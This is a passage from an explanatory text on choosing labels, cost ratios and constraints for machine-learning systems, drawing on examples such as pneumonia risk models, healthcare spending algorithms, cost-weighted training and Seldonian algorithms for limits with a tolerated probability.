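Caruana and colleagues later trained a different kind of model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It adds up a separate curve for each input and for some pairs of inputs, so a doctor can inspect and redraw each curve. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. The model again associated asthma with lower risk, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains the last two patterns as well. A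 readable model only helps if someone recognises the error, and most errors will be less obvious to a doctor than the one about asthma.

In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana notes that the unrepaired model works well for health insurers, because they want to know how patients will fare under the care they usually get, which is what the data describe.

### Several aims in one score

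The fairness chapter uses college admissions to show how an organisation can lose some of its aims when it reduces them to one number. Admissions officers may care about academic promise, leadership, need and what an applicant would add to campus life, but a model needs a single target. If a college chooses predicted grades, it ignores the other aims and also favours applicants who will take easy courses.

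The usual remedy is a weighted sum. Suppose the clinic cares about both need and spending, and gives need a weight of w and spending, in thousands of pounds, a weight of 1 − w. Patient A then scores 8w + 5(1 − w), or 5 + 3w, and patient B scores 6w + 7(1 − w), or 7 − w. A gets the place only if w is above 0.5. Someone has to choose w, just as someone has to choose the doctor's 99-to-1 weighting of errors, and according to the chapter, people rarely debate such weights properly.

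Rules that people write by hand can also fail to serve their purpose. The chapter cites research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on US housing assistance, in which authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rent burdens. Helping those households seems closer to the policy's basic purpose, and nobody could easily tell from the rules whether the choice was deliberate. Choosing a target for a model at least forces officials to write down what they are trying to achieve, so others can object to it.

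### When acting on the score changes the data

Police forces often use arrests as a proxy for crime. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a year. Police patrol the first heavily and make arrests for 20% of offences there, but they patrol the second lightly and make arrests for only 10%. A model trained on the 20 arrests in the first district and the 10 in the second predicts more crime in the first. The police therefore keep patrolling it heavily and make 20 arrests there again, which seems to confirm the prediction even though the districts have equal crime.

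Perfect crime data would not entirely solve this. The chapter argues that a police force that wants to reduce crime needs to know where patrols deter it, and that finding out requires experiments. Predicting where crime will happen doesn't show where patrols would deter it.

Feedback can also expose an error. If a hospital had used the pneumonia model to send asthmatic patients home, more of them would have died. A model retrained on those deaths would eventually have rated asthmatic patients as high-risk. The spending model lacks even this kind of correction. If patient A never gets extra appointments, her recorded spending may stay low and the model may keep ranking her below B.

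### Predicting who would benefit

The industry still uses cost as a measure of success. *AI Helps Managed Care Identify High-Risk Patients Sooner and More Precisely* (2025), Managed Healthcare Executive's report from a 2025 conference, supports its claim that AI better identifies high-risk patients with the finding that AI models found 41% of high-cost patients, against 29% for traditional methods. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) write in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* that programmes in Medicaid, the US public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, typically rank patients by predicted cost or predicted hospital use.

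Sheth and colleagues object that even a good measure of risk can be the wrong target. A comatose patient on a ventilator has high predicted costs but can gain little from a community health worker's call. A patient who has just started insulin may cost less but gain more. They therefore tested a model that predicts how much the programme would reduce a patient's emergency visits and hospital stays.

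The study covered 9,266 high-risk adults in Washington State. From May to August 2024, every clinic ranked patients by predicted risk. From September to December, one group of clinics ranked them by predicted benefit while the other continued as before. Outreach staff did not know which method had produced their lists. The researchers compared the change in acute visits between the two groups and found that ranking by benefit led to 92.4 fewer visits per 1,000 patient-months (95% confidence interval 72.0 to 113.0). Among the 2,845 patients who took part in the programme, the reduction was 208.4.

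The result is promising, but the clinics were not randomly assigned. About 31% of the patients took part. If only they could benefit, a difference of 208.4 among them would imply a difference of about 64 across all patients, but the observed difference was 92.4. The gap could be due to chance or to some other change at the clinics. Some of the researchers also work for Waymark, which runs the programme, and health plans pay for its services out of the savings from fewer acute visits.

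The benefit model is also vulnerable to omitted variable bias because it was trained on records of past participation. Patients who answer a health worker's call may already be better at managing their illness.

### What the model is meant to know

Boge argues in *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning* that misalignment in research can concern knowledge rather than moral values. He distinguishes what researchers want for its own sake, such as truth, knowledge or understanding, from what helps them get it, such as predictive accuracy. A system is epistemically misaligned if its objective does not fit the kind of knowledge the researchers want.

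Researchers sometimes knowingly let a system optimise the wrong thing. AlphaFold2 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, and its loss function mainly measures how far predicted atoms are from their true positions. It does not reward an explanation of how proteins fold, which biologists also want.

Boge worries more about inadvertent misalignment. Particle physicists trained networks to compress and reconstruct images of ordinary particle jets, hoping that poor reconstruction would reveal unknown physics. The method looked promising until a 2021 study swapped the ordinary and unusual images and found that it no longer detected anomalies. The networks had reconstructed the unusual images poorly because those images were more complex, and the loss function had rewarded the networks for reproducing bright pixels.

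The pneumonia model fits this second description well. Everyone involved wanted fewer deaths, so they had no moral disagreement to settle. Doctors needed to know how dangerous pneumonia would be without hospital care, but the model learned how dangerous it had been with whatever care each patient received. This difference was hard to notice because the model did well in tests.

The spending algorithm only partly fits Boge's argument. Its developers chose cost deliberately but apparently did not realise how much it understated illness in Black patients, a gap in knowledge that the new label narrowed. But perfect knowledge of every patient's health would not settle whether the place should go to the sickest patient, the one who would benefit most or the one whose care would save the most money. Boge's argument does not remove the need to make that moral choice.

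His claim that only inadvertent misalignment should really worry us is also less convincing outside research. Biologists who know what AlphaFold2 leaves out can study it by other means, but patient A still loses her place if a hospital knowingly ranks patients by cost.

### Finding the error before deployment

A team can start by training a model on each plausible label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, and looking at the patients the models rank differently. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a first test that needs fewer resources. Its method, AEquity, estimates how many examples a small neural network needs to learn the patterns in each group's data. If the estimates for Black and White patients with the same label differ, the label may mean different things in the two groups.

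In a sample of 1,024 patients from a care-management data set, the estimates for high-risk patients differed between the two groups by a factor of about 1.4 when the label was total cost. When the label was chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically significant. The test used a case whose answer researchers already knew. A useless label can also pass this test, since a label assigned by coin toss would be equally uninformative for both groups.

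The team can then ask the people responsible for the decision to compare cases. The clinic might show its nurses 20 pairs of patients on whom the candidate labels disagree, since pairs on which they agree wouldn't help the team choose between labels. The nurses would say which patient in each pair should get the place, without seeing the scores. If they keep choosing patients like A, spending is probably the wrong label. But the nurses may share the bias, as the doctors' enrolment choices suggest, so their answers are better used as a reason to investigate than as a new label.

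It also helps to check the score against outcomes the model was not trained to predict. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity*, a 2026 framework, recommends an independent audit of what the target measures and for whom. In the spending case, comparing scores with clinical records for each group would have exposed the problem before any patient lost a place. Blood tests, for example, showed that Black patients had worse diabetes than White patients with the same score.

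A check against intensive care admissions would have caught the asthma error, because a group of patients with few deaths but very frequent intensive care is probably not safe to send home. Comparing labels would not have caught it, because death was a reasonable thing to predict.

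## Should the decision-maker's trade-offs go into training or be applied afterwards?

Even with a sound label, a team must also account for how bad the decision-maker considers each kind of error. For the X-ray tool, the doctor considers a missed case of pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Engineers can build this ratio into the loss function, where it influences what the model learns, or they can train the model without it and apply it to the predictions afterwards. In experiments by Autor and colleagues, the first method usually gave worse results, even by the doctor's weighting of errors, although it is common and seems more faithful to the doctor's wishes.

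### Two ways to use the same ratio

The doctor's 1% threshold came from comparing the expected losses of treating and not treating, and the same comparison works for any pair of costs. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm (a false positive), C_FN the cost of a missed case (a false negative) and q the patient's probability of pneumonia. If correct decisions cost nothing, treatment is cheaper when

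q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This is a case of the general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to choose the class with the lowest expected cost. Only the ratio between the costs of the two kinds of error matters, so nobody has to assign a monetary value to a missed case.

The formula also works in reverse, so a threshold of t implies that a missed case is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. A tool that flags patients above 20% risk, for example, treats a missed case as four times as bad. *From Data to Decision* (2025) applies the formula to failures in optical networks and contrasts it with the usual practice of tuning the threshold to maximise accuracy or a similar score. A threshold tuned that way also implies a ratio, which probably nobody chose.

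The other method multiplies the loss on every pneumonia film by 99 during training. If the model predicts p for films whose true probability is q, its average weighted log loss is

−99q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when 99q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), so the best prediction is

p = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)

Weighting multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 99. A true probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, which become 99 to 19, or about 84%. The 84% combines the patient's chance of having pneumonia with the doctor's view of how serious each kind of error is, so it is higher than the chance alone. The right threshold for these inflated predictions is 50%, which they pass exactly when the true probability passes 1%. If both models learn equally well, the two methods therefore select the same patients.

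Engineers can also get the effect of weighting by changing the training data. Elkan proved a theorem on how much to change the proportion of negative examples. For a ratio of 99 to 1, engineers would keep one in 99 of the films without pneumonia and use the ordinary 50% threshold. A collection of 9,900 such films would shrink to 100, leaving the model far fewer to learn from.

### Why weighting could weaken learning

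Autor and colleagues use the term "aligned learning premise" for the belief that training on the human's objective gives better results by that objective. They test it by two standards. External alignment, as described earlier, concerns the human's expected utility. Internal alignment concerns the machine's own loss function, and holds if training produces the model that does best on that function. Internal alignment therefore fails if a model trained without weights, and adjusted afterwards, has a lower weighted loss than a model trained to minimise the weighted loss.

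Their explanation treats the model as if it had two tasks, first learning which patterns in the films separate sick patients from healthy ones, and then selecting a number to output based on what it has learned. Weighting gives the right incentive for the second task. But the loss function also determines which patterns the model learns, because training changes the model's parameters in whatever direction reduces the loss.

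Suppose a model predicts a 40% chance of pneumonia for every film in a set, when the true probability is 20% for half of them and 60% for the other half. Learning to tell the two halves apart reduces the ordinary log loss by about 13%. If pneumonia films count 99 times as much as the others, the best prediction is 98.5% for every film before the model can tell the halves apart, and 96.1% for one half and 99.3% for the other afterwards. The predictions hardly change, and the weighted loss falls by only about 7%. In the extreme case where only pneumonia films count, the model can minimize its loss by predicting 100% for every film, without learning to tell them apart. Increasing all the weights would not help, because engineers would have to make each training step smaller to compensate.

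This argument does not hold at every probability. Suppose instead that the model predicts 1% for films whose true probabilities are 0.2% and 1.8%. Telling these apart reduces the ordinary loss by about 7% but the weighted loss by about 15%. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities. These are also the distinctions that matter to a doctor with a threshold of 1%, since she would treat the patients at 20% and 60% alike. Weighting can therefore weaken learning in theory, but only experiments can show whether it does in practice.

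### The X-ray and image experiments

The X-ray experiment used 91,324 chest films from a public collection, each with a single software-generated label that named one disease or "no finding". The researchers used 70% of the films for training, 20% for testing and 10% for validation. The model was a 121-layer neural network already trained on ordinary photographs. For the second experiment, they took a vision transformer (a more recent type of network) with 86 million parameters and trained it further on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images.

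In most versions of the experiments, one class had 99 times the weight of any other. The researchers trained one group of models with these weights and another without them. For the second group, they then multiplied each predicted probability by its class's weight and rescaled the results to add up to one. If pneumonia had the higher weight, an X-ray with a 2% probability of pneumonia and a 90% probability of a collapsed lung would count as pneumonia, because 0.02 × 99 is greater than 0.9.

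The researchers trained each version five times, and the table gives the averages. They scaled the weights so that a model that had learned nothing about the images would start with the same expected loss under both methods. Weighted loss measures internal alignment, and lower is better. Classification utility, which counts each correct answer according to its class's weight, measures external alignment, and higher is better.

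| Class given extra weight | Weighted loss, weights in training | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Utility, weights in training | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
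| All X-ray classes, with rarer ones weighted more | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting afterwards gave a lower average weighted loss in all seven versions. For pneumonia, it did better after every epoch (a full pass through the training data) in every run, and its best loss was about 7% lower on average. In every version except infiltration, the worst run adjusted afterwards beat the best run trained with the weights. The gains in utility were smaller and disappeared for two of the diseases. This makes sense, because a better probability affects utility only when it changes how a film is classified.

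Autor and colleagues also tested the pneumonia model trained without weights and left unadjusted. It did worse on both measures than the model trained with weights. A team that compares only these two approaches will correctly conclude that weighting helps, but will miss the better option of training without weights and applying the doctor's ratio afterwards.

The evidence has several weaknesses. For both methods, Autor and colleagues reported each run's best result on the test films, but a hospital would have to decide when to stop training without seeing such results. Only 0.3% of the training films were pneumonia cases. If the proportion was similar in the test films, they included roughly 55 cases, so a few films could noticeably change the utility. The study measured classifications of stored films, not treatment decisions or patients' health. It is a National Bureau of Economic Research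 working paper, and according to its cover page, such papers have not been peer-reviewed. No independent team appears to have repeated the X-ray experiment.

The most important limit for the X-ray tool is that these models chose among many classes, whereas the doctor only decides whether to treat for pneumonia. Autor and colleagues report that earlier work by three of them on that two-class problem found an effect in the same direction that was statistically significant but economically small. They infer that the problem grows with the number of classes. A hospital with a yes-or-no tool should therefore not expect accuracy to improve much by applying its trade-offs after training.

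The explanation is also less certain than the result. With a weight of 99, a few pneumonia films dominate training and make it noisier. By a common rule for weighted samples (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights), an average over 1,000 films, three of them showing pneumonia, is about as precise as an average over 55 equally weighted films. This noise alone might make weighted training worse, even if the incentive to learn were no weaker.

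Autor and colleagues consider a related explanation, that estimates are more precise without weights. They object that, if this were so, the unweighted model would have won even without adjustment, but it lost. This objection is not convincing, since the unadjusted model lost at least partly because its predictions did not reflect the 99-to-1 ratio, so its loss is weak evidence of how much it had learned. The experiments do not separate the two explanations, but the practical advice is the same under both.

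### When weighted training helps

The case for adjusting afterwards assumes that the model can represent the true probabilities reasonably well. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* shows that, if the model can represent them exactly, training normally and then moving the threshold gives the lowest possible cost as the amount of data grows. If it can't, moving the threshold is no longer optimal, and the best model depends on the cost ratio. The paper recommends weighted training, based on this analysis and tests on several real data sets.

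*Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency* (Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe, 2025) gives an example that shows why. Each case has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the true probability that a case is positive depends on x₁ divided by x₂. If a missed case is five times as bad as a false alarm, the probability threshold is 1/6, and the right rule is to flag a case when x₁ is above −0.8 times x₂. With x₁ on the horizontal axis, this boundary is a sloping line.

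A linear model, which can only add up its inputs with fixed weights, could draw that line. But training it on the ordinary loss gives x₂ zero weight, because that fits the probabilities best overall. The boundary is then vertical, and changing the threshold moves it left or right but cannot tilt it, so the model will make some wrong decisions at any threshold. Training the same model on a loss function that includes the decision-maker's trade-offs can produce the right slope.

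Finocchiaro and colleagues then trained linear models on samples of 500 cases and averaged the results over 100 random starts. On a German credit data set with a cost ratio of 5 to 1, the average cost was 0.796 after ordinary training, 0.685 after ordinary training with a search for the best threshold, and 0.627 after weighted training. The threshold search produced most of the improvement, but weighted training reduced the cost further. The weighted model classified only 50% of cases correctly, against 69% for the ordinary model. If the costs are right, this lower accuracy is acceptable, because the weighted model makes many low-cost errors to avoid a few high-cost ones.

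Results on two data sets with three classes were less clear. Searching for thresholds raised the cost above that of ordinary training, and weighted training made little difference. The researchers suggest that good thresholds are harder to find when there are more classes. Autor and colleagues avoided that search by calculating the adjustment directly from the weights. When Finocchiaro and colleagues used a larger network instead of a linear model, the advantage of including costs in training shrank.

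These findings are compatible with the X-ray results. A network with 121 layers can represent much more complicated patterns than a linear model, so there is less need to focus it on a single boundary. Autor's lecture slides *Roy Models Part 2* (2026) offer a way to compare the two cases using ROC curves. An ROC curve plots the share of sick patients a model catches against the share of healthy patients it flags, at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the hospital along the curve, while better learning raises the curve. In the X-ray experiment, weighted training seems to have produced a lower curve. With a small model, it can raise the curve near the point the hospital cares about, though it may lower the rest.

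*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026), which gives every example its own cost, is the closest thing to an independent check. None of the cost-sensitive training methods it compared consistently beat ordinary training on real data sets, although they clearly helped on an artificial one. Most of these tests kept the network's image or text features fixed. Letting the network adapt its features to the task reduced costs by much more than any choice of weights. These results support the view that weighting is often unnecessary, but not the stronger claim that it does harm.

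Weighting may have a further use when the cost of an error is unknown at the time of the decision. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) gives each example a training weight of 1 + λc, where c is the cost of the failure and λ controls how much that cost matters. If λ is 2, a failure with a cost of 0.5 gets a weight of 2, and one with a cost of 4 gets a weight of 9. The threshold formula needs a cost for each new case, and the robot's operators may not know beforehand whether a failure would mean a scratched wall or a fall down the stairs. Weighted training can make the model more sensitive to situations that tend to come before high-cost failures. The operators could also train a second model to predict the cost. According to the study, some of the gains in its neural network may have come from repeating examples in the training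 data rather than from the costs themselves.

The main reason to try weighted training is therefore that the model is small or simple. To find out which version works better, a team can train the model both ways, set the right threshold for the unweighted version, and then compare their total errors on cases neither has seen, weighting each error by the decision-maker's trade-offs.

### Rare conditions

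Engineers also use weights to stop a model from neglecting a rare class. If 1% of films show pneumonia, a model that never predicts pneumonia is right 99% of the time. Giving pneumonia films 99 times the weight makes the two classes count equally in training. This weight happens to match the doctor's ratio, but it comes from how rare the disease is, not from anyone's view of how bad a missed case is.

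Confusing the two can cause a serious error. Suppose a supplier weights pneumonia 99 to 1 because it is rare, and the hospital then applies its own 1% threshold to the output. This counts the factor of 99 twice. An output of 1% corresponds to a true probability of about 0.01%, or one patient in 9,800, so the tool would flag almost everybody.

The rarity of a disease does not change the threshold for a calibrated model, because each decision has the same expected loss for a patient with a 2% probability of disease, whether the disease is common or rare. Weighting may still help a particular model learn a rare class, but a suitable weight can be hard to find. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses networks in which engineers retrain only the last layer. The error on each class depends on the number of features relative to the number of training examples, so a weight that works for one model may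 be wrong for another. In the X-ray experiment, weighting all classes during training to correct for their rarity also did worse than applying the same weights afterwards.

When a disease becomes more or less common, the probabilities need adjusting rather than the threshold. Suppose pneumonia appeared in 1% of the training films, and the hospital now uses the tool in a clinic where 10% of patients have it. The standard correction multiplies the probability of pneumonia by 10 (10% divided by 1%) and the probability of no pneumonia by about 0.91 (90% divided by 99%), then rescales them to add up to one. This raises a patient's score from 0.5% to about 5.2%, which is above the 1% threshold. The correction assumes that pneumonia looks the same on films from both places. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) corrects the score for how common the disease is, then compares it with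 a threshold based on how serious each kind of error is.

### What later adjustment means for control

When the ratio stays outside the model, a hospital can change it without retraining, which is valuable because 99 is only an illustration. Autor's slides summarise a study by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu of 4.7 million chest X-ray cases read by 3,199 radiologists in the US veterans' health system. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu used the radiologists' diagnoses and the misses discovered later to estimate that, on average, the radiologists acted as if a missed case was 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio implies a threshold of about 13%, so the patient with a probability of 8% would not get treatment, although they would at a ratio of 99.

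If the hospital adopted the lower ratio, it could start using the 13% threshold the same day. It could also use different ratios for different patients. For someone with a dangerous reaction to antibiotics, a false alarm might be five times as bad as usual, so her threshold would be 5/(5 + 99), or about 4.8%. If the model had been trained with a single ratio of 99, the hospital would have to undo that weighting before it could make such changes.

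The hospital can undo the weighting if it knows the weight. Dividing the odds by 99 turns an output of 84% back into about 5%. A doctor who doesn't know the weight could easily mistake 84% for the patient's actual chance of having pneumonia. Autor and colleagues generalise this correction to several classes, but caution that the recovered probabilities may still be poorly calibrated. Some of the loss functions that Finocchiaro and colleagues favour for small models train the model to make the decision directly, without producing a probability, so a new ratio requires retraining. They accept this drawback and note that ordinary training suits cases where the costs are unknown or vary between users.

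This flexibility depends on calibration. Suppose the model overstates low risks, so that only 0.5% of patients with a score of 1% have pneumonia. A hospital that treats everyone above 1% then acts as if a missed case were 199 times as bad as a false alarm, although the ratio in its written policy is 99. Checking calibration at low risks takes a lot of data. Among 1,000 patients with a true risk of 1%, about 10 will have pneumonia, but chance could easily make it 7 or 13. With 10,000 patients, the hospital would expect about 100 cases, give or take 10, so it could measure the risk much more precisely.

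If the probabilities are unreliable, the hospital can instead try many thresholds on past cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost. The model then only has to rank patients well, but the hospital needs past cases with known diagnoses and has to repeat the search whenever it changes the ratio.

A hospital that uses several tools should fix the ratio rather than a raw score. The radiologists in the veterans' study differed in skill as well as in how they weighed errors, and those who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. In the study's model, two readers with the same ratio should both treat above the same probability of pneumonia. But a less skilled reader learns less from the same film, so the two should diagnose at different levels of suspicion. Requiring everyone to use the same level could therefore make decisions worse. Similarly, a score of 40 may mean different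 risks in two suppliers' tools, while a calibrated 1% means the same risk in both.

Someone with authority over treatment should choose the ratio. Among patients exactly at the 1% threshold, the hospital treats 99 people who do not have pneumonia for each one who does. At 13%, it treats about seven. Engineers can calculate these numbers, but deciding which is acceptable is a medical and ethical judgement. If a supplier sets the threshold and the hospital cannot change it, the supplier has made that judgement, even if a doctor signs every prescription.

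## How can people set limits and priorities for an optimiser?

The hospital has one main number to set for the X-ray tool, because the doctor only decides whether to treat. Other systems search through many possible prices, staff schedules or product designs for one that scores well. The people responsible for such an optimiser must decide how much of one aim they would give up for another, and what they will not accept at all. They can put a weight on each aim, set a hard constraint, or look at the best available compromises and choose one themselves.

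### Weights, constraints and the Pareto frontier

Suppose scheduling software finds three ways to staff a hospital ward for a week. The table gives costs in hundreds of pounds, so schedule A costs £10,000.

| Schedule | Cost | Hours of overtime | Cost plus 0.5 per hour of overtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 120 |
| B | 104 | 20 | 114 |
| C | 115 | 5 | 117.5 |

The cost already includes overtime pay, so a weight on overtime represents its other effects, such as tired nurses. If the manager sets the weight at 0.5, or £50 an hour, schedule B has the lowest total. The total is still lowest for B at any weight between 0.2 and about 0.73, so she does not need to be precise. Below 0.2 the software selects A, and above 0.73 it selects C.

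A hard constraint rules out any option that breaks it, however cheap. With a cap of 10 hours, only C remains. A cap is easy to understand, but its cost can be hard to see. Lowering the cap from 20 hours to 19 would rule out B, so the ward would have to use C and pay £1,100 more.

The Pareto frontier is the set of options in which no aim can be improved without worsening another. A, B and C are all on the frontier, but a schedule that cost 110 and needed 25 hours of overtime would not be, because B costs less and needs less overtime. A manager who sees all three can work out that moving from A to B costs £20 for each hour of overtime avoided, and moving from B to C costs about £73. She can then choose without setting a weight or a cap in advance.

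She may also see compromises that the optimiser would not choose at any weight. Suppose another schedule costs 111 and needs 12 hours. It is on the frontier, but it beats B only at weights above 0.875 and C only at weights below about 0.57. The optimiser would choose it under a cap of 15 hours, and a manager looking at the list might choose it too.

The frontier only helps if a person can understand it, and nobody can compare thousands of schedules by eye. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) notes that problems with four or more aims typically have a large set of Pareto-optimal solutions.

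Weights have a different weakness in that people often cannot interpret them. The ward's weight has a plain meaning in pounds per hour, but *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where the weight has none. An employer predicts job applicants' aptitude from a résumé score, which equals aptitude plus random noise. Applicants in one group have an average aptitude of 1, and those in the other an average of −1. Because of the noise, the most accurate prediction is two-thirds of the score. Predictions therefore average 0.67 for the first group, which is too low, and −0.67 for the second, which is too high. The average errors of the two groups differ by 0.67, although the objective does not mention groups, and more data would not reduce the gap.

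The employer could add a penalty for this gap to the objective, but would have to choose its weight. In simulations, keeping the gap below 0.1 required a weight of about 4.9, which Thomas and colleagues found only by analysing far more data than an employer would usually have. When they tried the same kind of penalty on real student records, a weight of 0.1 left a gap of 0.26, and a weight of 1 reduced it to 0.04. A suitable weight for one data set is therefore a poor guide to the next, whereas a limit of 0.1 on the gap means the same thing in both.

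### Limits with a tolerated probability

Real overtime also depends on who falls ill, so a way of scheduling that kept within the cap on past data may exceed it later. Thomas and colleagues address this with what they call Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*. For the ward, the method would work like this:

1. The manager defines the unwanted behaviour, here an average of more than 10 hours of overtime a week, and the probability of it that she will tolerate, say 5%.
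2. The algorithm splits the ward's records into two parts. It uses the first part to select one candidate, a cheap rule for making schedules that seems likely to pass the test in the next step.
3. It applies the candidate to the second part and calculates an upper bound on average overtime, with 95% confidence.
4. If the bound is 10 hours or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

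The designer of the algorithm has to ensure that Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where D is the data, a(D) is the rule the algorithm returns, g(a(D)) is that rule's true average overtime minus 10, and δ is 0.05.

Suppose the candidate averages 9 hours over 100 test weeks, with a standard deviation of 4. The usual formula, based on Student's t distribution, gives an upper bound of about 9.7 hours, so the candidate passes. With the same average over only 25 weeks, the bound would be about 10.4, and the manager would get no solution.

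The test needs its own data because the algorithm compares many rules in step 2, and one of them may look good by luck. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an early version of the work, explains that selecting a candidate with access to the test data could bias the result. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), the algorithm also widens the confidence interval during selection, because repeated comparisons on the first part of the data make it overestimate the chance that its candidate will pass.

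The 5% is the chance that unrepresentative data lead the algorithm to return a rule whose true average overtime is above 10 hours. The manager could easily misread it as the share of weeks in which overtime will exceed 10 hours, but under a rule with an average of 9.7, that would happen often. If she worries about the worst weeks, she has to add a limit for them in step 1, for example on the share of weeks with more than 20 hours.

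Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, proposes both kinds of limit. His system simulates each decision rule in many possible futures and admits only those that stay below a set probability of breaking a constraint and a set average loss in the worst cases. It then compares the admitted rules by expected utility. This order is sensible because a large saving then cannot offset an unacceptable risk. But the estimates depend on which futures someone thought to simulate, whereas a Seldonian test can use records of what happened.

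### How well the method has worked

Thomas and colleagues tested their method on the records of 43,303 students in Brazil, predicting grades in the first three semesters of university from nine entrance exams. They defined the unwanted behaviour as a difference of more than 0.05 grade points between the average errors for men and women, and accepted a 5% chance of it. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, with gaps of 0.27 or 0.28 on a four-point scale. Three versions of their Seldonian algorithm had gaps between 0.01 and 0.03, but made slightly less accurate predictions overall.

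Each prediction came from a model trained on all the other students, so the training sets were almost identical, and the experiment is weak evidence of how often the method would fail on fresh data. A second experiment provides better evidence. The researchers drew 250 random training sets at each of several sizes, predicted whether a student's average would reach 3.0, and tried five definitions of fairness. The Seldonian algorithms broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials under every definition. Two existing methods for fair classification each broke it too often under at least one definition. With small training sets, the Seldonian algorithms sometimes lost accuracy or returned no solution.

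A simulation of type 1 diabetes compared a limit with a penalty. Two algorithms adjusted the rule that calculates how much insulin a patient takes before a meal. One had a penalty for low blood sugar in its objective, yet often proposed changes that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm, which used the limit, made no such change in 200 trials and could improve treatment with one to five months of simulated data. Thomas and colleagues say that neither algorithm is meant for direct clinical use.

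The main drawback is the amount of data needed. In the job applicant problem, the strict version of the algorithm needed about 300,000 applicants before it returned a solution more than half the time. A version that relies on approximations, such as the t distribution in the ward example, needed about 10,000. Strict bounds could require too much data to be practical for a single ward. If weekly overtime can be anything from 0 to 60 hours, one common strict bound (Hoeffding's inequality) would need about 5,400 test weeks, or more than a century, to show that an observed average of 9 hours means a true average below 10.

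*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) extends the approach to an agent that may have to work with different teammates. The user supplies several measures of undesirable behaviour, each with its own confidence level. The algorithm discards every candidate policy that fails a test on recorded data, then selects the remaining policy with the highest estimated return. If every candidate fails, it outputs no solution.

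*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also turns a user's tolerance for risk directly into a constraint. It points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify a solution it returns but cannot regulate one that another algorithm has already trained. For example, a hospital that buys its scheduling software could run the safety test on it, but the test would not repair the software if it failed.

### Where limits fail

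A limit protects only against the harm it describes. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not deal with undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. The ward's software might keep overtime at 5 hours by giving one nurse every night shift, or by leaving too few staff on Sundays. Schedule C would then look best for a reason the manager would reject. A proxy can fail in a limit as it can in an objective, for example if nurses stop recording their overtime.

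Limits can also conflict. In the job applicant problem, the employer might want the two groups to have similar average predictions as well as similar average errors. If the prediction is s times the résumé score, the average predictions differ by 2s and the average errors by 2s − 2, so these differences cannot both be close to zero. A Seldonian algorithm should then usually return no solution, which is more useful than a compromise that nobody notices. The people in charge still have to decide which limit to relax.

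Each additional limit also adds a chance of error. If the manager sets ten limits and tolerates a 5% probability of breaking each, the probability of breaking at least one could be as high as 50%. To keep that probability to 5% at most, she could tolerate only 0.5% for each limit, but the algorithm would then need more data.

The guarantee also no longer holds if future weeks are unlike the recorded ones. A rule tested on summer rotas may exceed the cap during a winter flu outbreak. The group behind the method, UMass' *AI Safety Research*, lists on its news page separate Seldonian algorithms for populations that change between training and use, conditions that change over time, and delayed effects. The ward would need something like the last of these if a schedule kept overtime low this month but led nurses to resign next year. A manager who uses the basic version should repeat the test when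 conditions change, and decide beforehand what the ward will do if the algorithm returns no solution, since the old schedule may not be a safe fallback.

### Learning priorities from comparisons

People who cannot name a weight can often say which of two options they prefer. If the manager prefers schedule B to A, her weight on overtime must be above 0.2. If she also prefers B to C, it must be below about 0.73. The software could then show her two hypothetical schedules, one costing 100 with 30 hours of overtime and one costing 108 with 14 hours. If she preferred the more expensive one, her weight would have to be above 0.5, and the three answers together would narrow the range to between 0.5 and about 0.73.

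Most such systems use Bayesian optimisation, a method for problems where each trial is slow or expensive. A surrogate model predicts the result of every untried option and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. An acquisition function then scores the options by how useful a trial would be, favouring those with promising or uncertain predictions. After each trial, the system refits the surrogate model to all the results.

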